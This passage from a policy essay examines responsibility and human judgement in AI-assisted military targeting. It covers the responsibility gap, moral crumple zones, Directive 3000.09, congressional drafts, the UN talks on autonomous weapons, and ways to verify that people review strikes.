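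### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that machines can cause deaths for which no person can fairly answer. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 article about machines that learn. His argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A learning machine can develop behaviour that neither its makers nor its users can foresee or control.
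3. For some of what such a machine does, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in his 2007 article "Killer Robots":

1. A war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers of a truly autonomous weapon cannot fairly answer for its choices if they did not intend them and had warned users of the risk.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for choices that the commander could neither predict nor control.
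4. The machine cannot answer either, because punishment would mean nothing to it.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Critics mostly attack the claim about the commander. They argue that an officer who fires artillery knows a shell may land in the wrong place and remains responsible for taking that risk, and that a commander who chooses to use an autonomous weapon takes the same kind of risk. Sparrow anticipated this reply and argued that the comparison ignores the weapon's autonomy. He thought a weapon that truly makes its own choices is more like a soldier, whose crimes we do not automatically blame on the officer who sent him.

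The critics' reply is strongest when the commander knows how often the system fails and in what conditions, as artillery officers roughly do. If nobody has tested the system, the commander is taking a risk of unknown size. But people still decide to field or use an untested system, and they can answer for that decision. Cutting review before a system is fielded therefore shifts much of the responsibility to the officials who approved it.

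Minab fits what political theorists call the problem of many hands better than it fits the gap. People approved the target, and the suspected error did not come from a machine that had learned unexpected behaviour. In a problem of many hands, so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to blame any one of them. AI can make this worse by adding a supplier, a data team and a model's developers to the list. Good records would help, since an investigator can at least discover what each person contributed.

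### What an approval button proves

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives that holds hearings but does not write laws, took testimony on military AI. In its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the commission named accountability as one of the urgent questions. Oliverio reported that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control of decisions that rely on AI. Their warning was expert testimony, not a finding about Minab or any other strike.

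A log entry can prove that an officer approved a target at 3.14 am, but not that the officer saw the evidence, understood it or could have said no. If an officer has approved 400 targets and refused none, the proposals may all have been good, or the officer may have stopped judging them. An investigator could test this by looking for obvious errors in the proposals and checking whether the officer caught them.

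The button may also lead people to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the system. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many people blamed the operators, who had acted on what the panel led them to believe.

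A junior officer who approves targets is in a similar position. The log contains the officer's name and the exact time, but may not mention the officials who set the deadline or cut the civilian-harm team. The Pentagon says "the human operator and the chain of command" are responsible, which could cover all of them. But it is easier to prove who approved a target than who made a careful review impossible. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has held a junior officer accountable for Minab, so the crumple zone remains a risk in that case.

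### Is it fair to blame someone who could not refuse?

There is a good argument for holding reviewers responsible even when they are short of time. They accept a duty that protects other people's lives and, unlike outsiders, they can stop a strike. If haste were always an excuse, careful reviewers might have less reason to insist on more time. A reviewer who sees a playground in the image and approves the strike anyway has no excuse, even if the review lasts only twenty seconds.

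Blaming someone for failing to refuse makes sense only if refusal was a real option. An officer who had only a label and 72 seconds had neither the evidence nor the time to find the error, even with full authority to delay the strike. Punishing that officer would be unfair and would do little to prevent another mistake, because the next reviewer would have the same information and deadline.

A reviewer can be required to explain a decision without being punished for it. It is reasonable to ask what the screen showed and why it was convincing. Blame should depend on how much control each person had, which in Minab would include control over the schedule, staffing and data upkeep. A commander who knows reviews are too short can add staff, drop targets or accept the risk openly. If haste excused the reviewers and nobody above them had to answer for it, a commander could protect everyone involved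 from blame by giving the reviewers even less time.

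## Which rules and designs could restore time for judgement?

A measure gives people more time for judgement only if it lengthens the decision window or reduces the number of decisions each person has to make within it. When reviews are too short, a commander's easiest remedy is to require a second approval, but this may add no scrutiny if the second officer has three minutes and the same screen. Some measures that don't add time are still worth having because they give people better evidence or reveal that reviews are too short.

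### What one state can do alone

A state can adopt several such measures without waiting for a treaty or for its rivals.

| Measure | Effect on time for judgement | Main cost in a fast attack |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on targets per reviewer | Fewer decisions for each person | Urgent targets may have to wait for a free reviewer |
| Delay where no threat is imminent | Longer window for targets that can wait | Small, if urgent cases are exempt |
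| Independent confirmation | Uses time, but improves the evidence | Seconds if software does it, perhaps too long if people do |
| Retained logs | None directly | Almost none |
| Authority to stop | Longer window if the attack pauses while a person decides | A mistaken stop may let an attacker through |
| Approval by a senior officer who sees only a summary | Adds a signature | More delay without better evidence |

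Medicine offers a precedent for limiting how many cases one person reviews. In the 1980s, reports emerged that overworked US laboratory staff were missing signs of cervical cancer. Federal rules then capped the number of slides one person may examine at 100 in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows almost five minutes per slide. The rules also forbid laboratories from using the limit as a performance target.

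A headquarters could give each reviewer at most 30 targets in a 12-hour shift, or 24 minutes for each. Twenty reviewers could then handle 600 targets a day, and a commander who wanted 1,000 would need 34 reviewers. The rule would have to define a target, since staff could otherwise count a whole air base as one. The headquarters would also need reviewers in reserve. Otherwise, if a missile launcher appeared in the evening after everyone had reached the limit, the headquarters would have to let it escape or break the rule.

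A mandatory delay could hold each target file for 24 hours unless the target was about to attack or move. After the first day, the force could still strike as often as before, because if 300 targets enter the queue every day, 300 also leave it. The greater danger is that staff would call every target urgent. A commander could discourage this by reporting the share of exceptions to a superior.

Waiting does little good unless somebody uses the time. Shaw and Nave found that people with no time limit can still follow most of the wrong advice they receive. At Minab, one more day would have helped only if somebody had then looked at a recent image. The delay should therefore come with a task, such as obtaining a new image or sending the file to a civilian-harm specialist. Civilians may also arrive during the 24 hours, so the crew still needs a brief check just before the strike.

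For a doubtful target, a second source may help more than extra minutes with the first. Software can compare two sensors within seconds, so even a ship under missile attack can use a second source for confirmation. When people have to find the second source, a force may be able to do this only for planned strikes, or for a sample of them. US laboratories use a similar sampling check and must re-examine at least 10 percent of the cervical slides they judge normal. If 10 of 1,000 approved targets are wrong, thoroughly rechecking a random 100 has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. This will miss most of the mistakes, but over several weeks the results will show the commander roughly how common they are.

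Airport security services test their staff by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. An army could similarly plant false targets in the lists its reviewers check and count how many they reject. This would be safest in exercises, because if somebody forgot to remove a false target from a live list, the force might bomb it.

From logs, a commander could see that the average review lasted 40 seconds, or that one officer had approved 400 targets in a row. Software can keep these logs without slowing anyone down, but somebody has to read them.

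An operator who has authority to stop a weapon also needs enough time to use that authority. If an air-defence gun attacks a new target every five seconds, and its operator takes 15 seconds to notice a mistake and press the stop button, the gun may attack three more targets in that time. Designers could make the gun pause after two attacks until it is given permission to continue. But in a mass drone attack, that pause could let a third drone through, so commanders would need a way to raise the limit in advance. For planned strikes, a reviewer's authority to stop an attack matters only if the reviewer can reject a target without the consent of the officer who proposed it.

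### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons deals mainly with how engineers design and test them. Several clauses in the latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), partly specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or request further input. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch its functions off.

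The directive doesn't define how much judgement is appropriate, or who decides. Human Rights Watch criticised both omissions. It also noted that the 2023 text replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official said at a briefing that the change was unintentional. It is reasonable to argue for leaving "appropriate" undefined, because a crew defending a ship can't have the 20 minutes that might suit a raid on a warehouse. But the department could set different minimum times for different uses, and the directive sets none.

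Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior US defence officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The officials have to verify that training and tests have shown that people can exercise judgement over the weapon. These approvals protect the time for review before fielding, but the design the officials approve also determines how much time an operator will have later.

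Some weapons need no senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles by shooting at objects such as missiles during sudden or mass attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that would write notification requirements for these waivers into federal law. Notification would make the waivers more visible without slowing them down.

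The exemption for "semi-autonomous" weapons may matter more for human judgement. These weapons attack only targets an operator has selected, but software may find, identify and prioritise the candidates. The directive sets no minimum time or evidence for the operator's choice. On a literal reading, an officer who clicks "accept" after two seconds has selected the target, so the missile that hits it counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

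### An overdue update and a Senate draft

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and requires him to review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* placed this "relatively obscure" document at the centre of a dispute in Washington over whether the rules on military AI are adequate. By early December there was no public sign of a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Members of Congress may know more than the public, because the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

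Trump's instructions could lead to a stricter directive or a looser one. The White House text calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but also for consistency with a policy of removing barriers to rapid deployment. A week after the order, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid update if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026). He emphasised the danger to American troops, allies and partners, who could suffer from a badly tested weapon.

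The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write stronger requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence act on 10 June. The Republican majority accepted text that largely followed a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, so its supporters did not see human control as a reason to avoid them.

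The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but explains it in more detail. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control if the system fails. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. None of these requirements sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of weapons per operator, so most of them would improve the evidence and controls without giving operators more time to decide.

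The draft might have its largest effect on reviews done before weapons are fielded, because it would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could then waive those reviews only if Congress allowed it. But the draft relies on the Pentagon's independent test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, and the department had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

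The committee proposed a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. A president might therefore have to make the final decision in person, but from options that software had helped to choose.

It is unclear what happened to these provisions after June. A committee draft becomes law only if both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. The same draft called for a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. According to the memorandum that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon was still preparing on 30 November in case Congress did not legislate for its own version of such a command. This suggests that the defence act was not yet law, but it does not show whether the rules on human control were still in the bill.

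### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed international rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule, as Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, explains.

A conference in December 2021 failed to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons and sent the subject back to a group of experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia did not want to restrict itself in advance. The United States preferred a non-binding text, which it said would clarify what international law already requires. That is a serious argument, since the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon. But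 a non-binding text gives a state little assurance that its rivals will accept the disadvantage of slower attacks.

By autumn 2026 the experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. They had dropped several safeguards to reach consensus. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report, says that American and Russian delegates got a requirement removed that a person verify AI-selected targets before a strike. They also had a provision on ethics removed, and the words "predictably" and "reliably" cut from the requirements for how systems should operate.

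Of these, the verification requirement would have affected the time for judgement most directly, because a force can't verify a target without giving somebody time to do it, though it might have allowed a 20-second check. Without an exception for defence, it could also have outlawed AI-controlled systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person can react, so a government could have had a defensible reason to oppose it. The word "predictably" matters for weapons that operate for hours without supervision, because their commanders have to make most of the judgement before launch, and can do so only if they know roughly what the weapons will attack.

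The next conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots in asking the conference to set a one-year deadline for negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 states supported such rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

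The governments agreed that experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The compromise lets the American and Russian governments take part without accepting that the result will bind them.

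Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, the Turkish outlet Anews reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for negotiations. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It noted that 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. That is more than the roughly 100 that Khaama Press counted, perhaps because a state can want negotiations without committing itself to binding rules soon.

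The Red Cross proposals would give people more say over some attacks. If a weapon may not target people on its own, somebody has to decide about each person or group before it fires. Limits on how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it makes would also bring a human back into the decision at regular intervals. For example, if a patrol boat needs new instructions every hour, its commander has a chance to notice that fishing boats have arrived.

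Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five of Russia's neighbours moved to leave it because they felt threatened. A treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use and give members a common standard, but it could face the same difficulty, because members with a dangerous neighbour would worry about being slower than that neighbour.

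### Software that only advises

All of these talks concern weapons that attack without anyone having to approve the strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Decision-support systems such as Maven or Lavender may therefore not be covered by the new rules, even if their users spend only seconds on each target. Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap because it applies only to weapons.

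A narrow treaty could make the problem worse. A state might comply with a ban on autonomous weapons by adding an operator who approves everything, which would make the weapon legal under the treaty without giving anyone more time to think. Such a ban also would not have covered the Minab strike, because people approved the target.

Governments could instead write rules for any software whose output serves as a basis for an attack. The rules might require that the person who approves a strike sees the underlying evidence and its date, has the power to refuse, and handles no more than a set number of cases per shift. Such rules would be harder to negotiate because they would affect ordinary headquarters work, much of which states keep secret. It would also be difficult to define which software the rules cover. A badly written rule could discourage armies from using a map that shows the age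 of each image, even though such a map might improve a decision.

### Channels for a crisis

Contact between rivals can give leaders more time to decide if a leader who sees an ambiguous warning can ask about it and has a reason to wait for the answer. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the following year the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link. They chose written messages partly because these are harder to misunderstand than a hurried conversation through interpreters.

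In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. How useful it is in a military crisis will depend on whether anyone answers and whether that person can speak for the armed forces. When an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, US diplomats had trouble reaching Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon. A government may stay silent because it is still finding out what happened, or because it does not want to reassure the other side.

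Even a channel that works perfectly is too slow to stop two automated systems that respond to each other every ten seconds. By the time an officer has found an interpreter, the exchange may be over. The channel could still stop escalation at the next stage, when leaders decide whether the incident was an attack. It would help more if both navies had programmed their boats to pause after a few responses, which would give officers time to call.

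Governments should start communicating before anything goes wrong. They can tell each other about exercises with autonomous weapons, mark uncrewed vessels and agree on signals that mean "withdraw". In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Advance notice has to reach the people who watch the screens and any software that makes the first assessment.

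### Could a state verify that its rival keeps people in control?

In one version of the review game, a state is willing to keep human review as long as its rival does, so it needs evidence of what the rival is doing. AI researchers are trying to explain the internal workings of models in terms people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz consider these methods too immature to convince experts everywhere. Even if these methods improved, inspectors could not tell from examining a model whether an officer has to approve its proposals, because that depends on a software setting and on orders.

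Outsiders can gather some evidence of whether people review each strike. If a weapon repeatedly fires two seconds after a target appears, a person probably did not approve each shot. A slow response is much weaker evidence that someone did, since engineers can program a weapon to wait 20 seconds before it fires. Inspectors who visited a command post could count the reviewers and compare that figure with the number of strikes. The comparison would give an upper limit on the average review time per target, though a government could hire more staff for the visit.

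Protected logs could provide stronger evidence. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that states record the human decision behind each attack and protect the record with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if even one character in the file changes. A state could give its rival the codes every day while keeping the files secret. In a dispute, the state could open the file for one strike, and inspectors could use the code to check that nobody had altered the file since the code was handed over.

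Inspectors would need to open only a sample of the files. If a state skipped human review in 5 percent of its strikes and the records showed this, inspectors who opened 60 files at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such strike. But the hash proves only that a file is unchanged, so inspectors couldn't use it to detect that an officer had approved a target without looking or that a computer had entered a false approval at the time. A state could also leave a strike out of the log, but the attacked country could detect this by comparing the number of files with the number of explosions.

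Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI, and recommend attention to confidence-building measures, which rely on transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Few governments would open targeting files to an enemy, even years later, but the United States could begin by publishing its current targeting doctrine, which is unclassified. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the only edition now available to the public dates from 2018.

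Publishing general rules about who must approve a strike would probably reveal little that an enemy could use, but exact review times are more sensitive. If an enemy knew that a headquarters always took at least 20 minutes to approve a strike, it could plan to fire its launchers and move them within 15. States could reduce this risk by publishing minimum review times only for fixed targets and keeping the rules for urgent targets secret. However, the secret rules would then cover the decisions that rivals most fear will be rushed.
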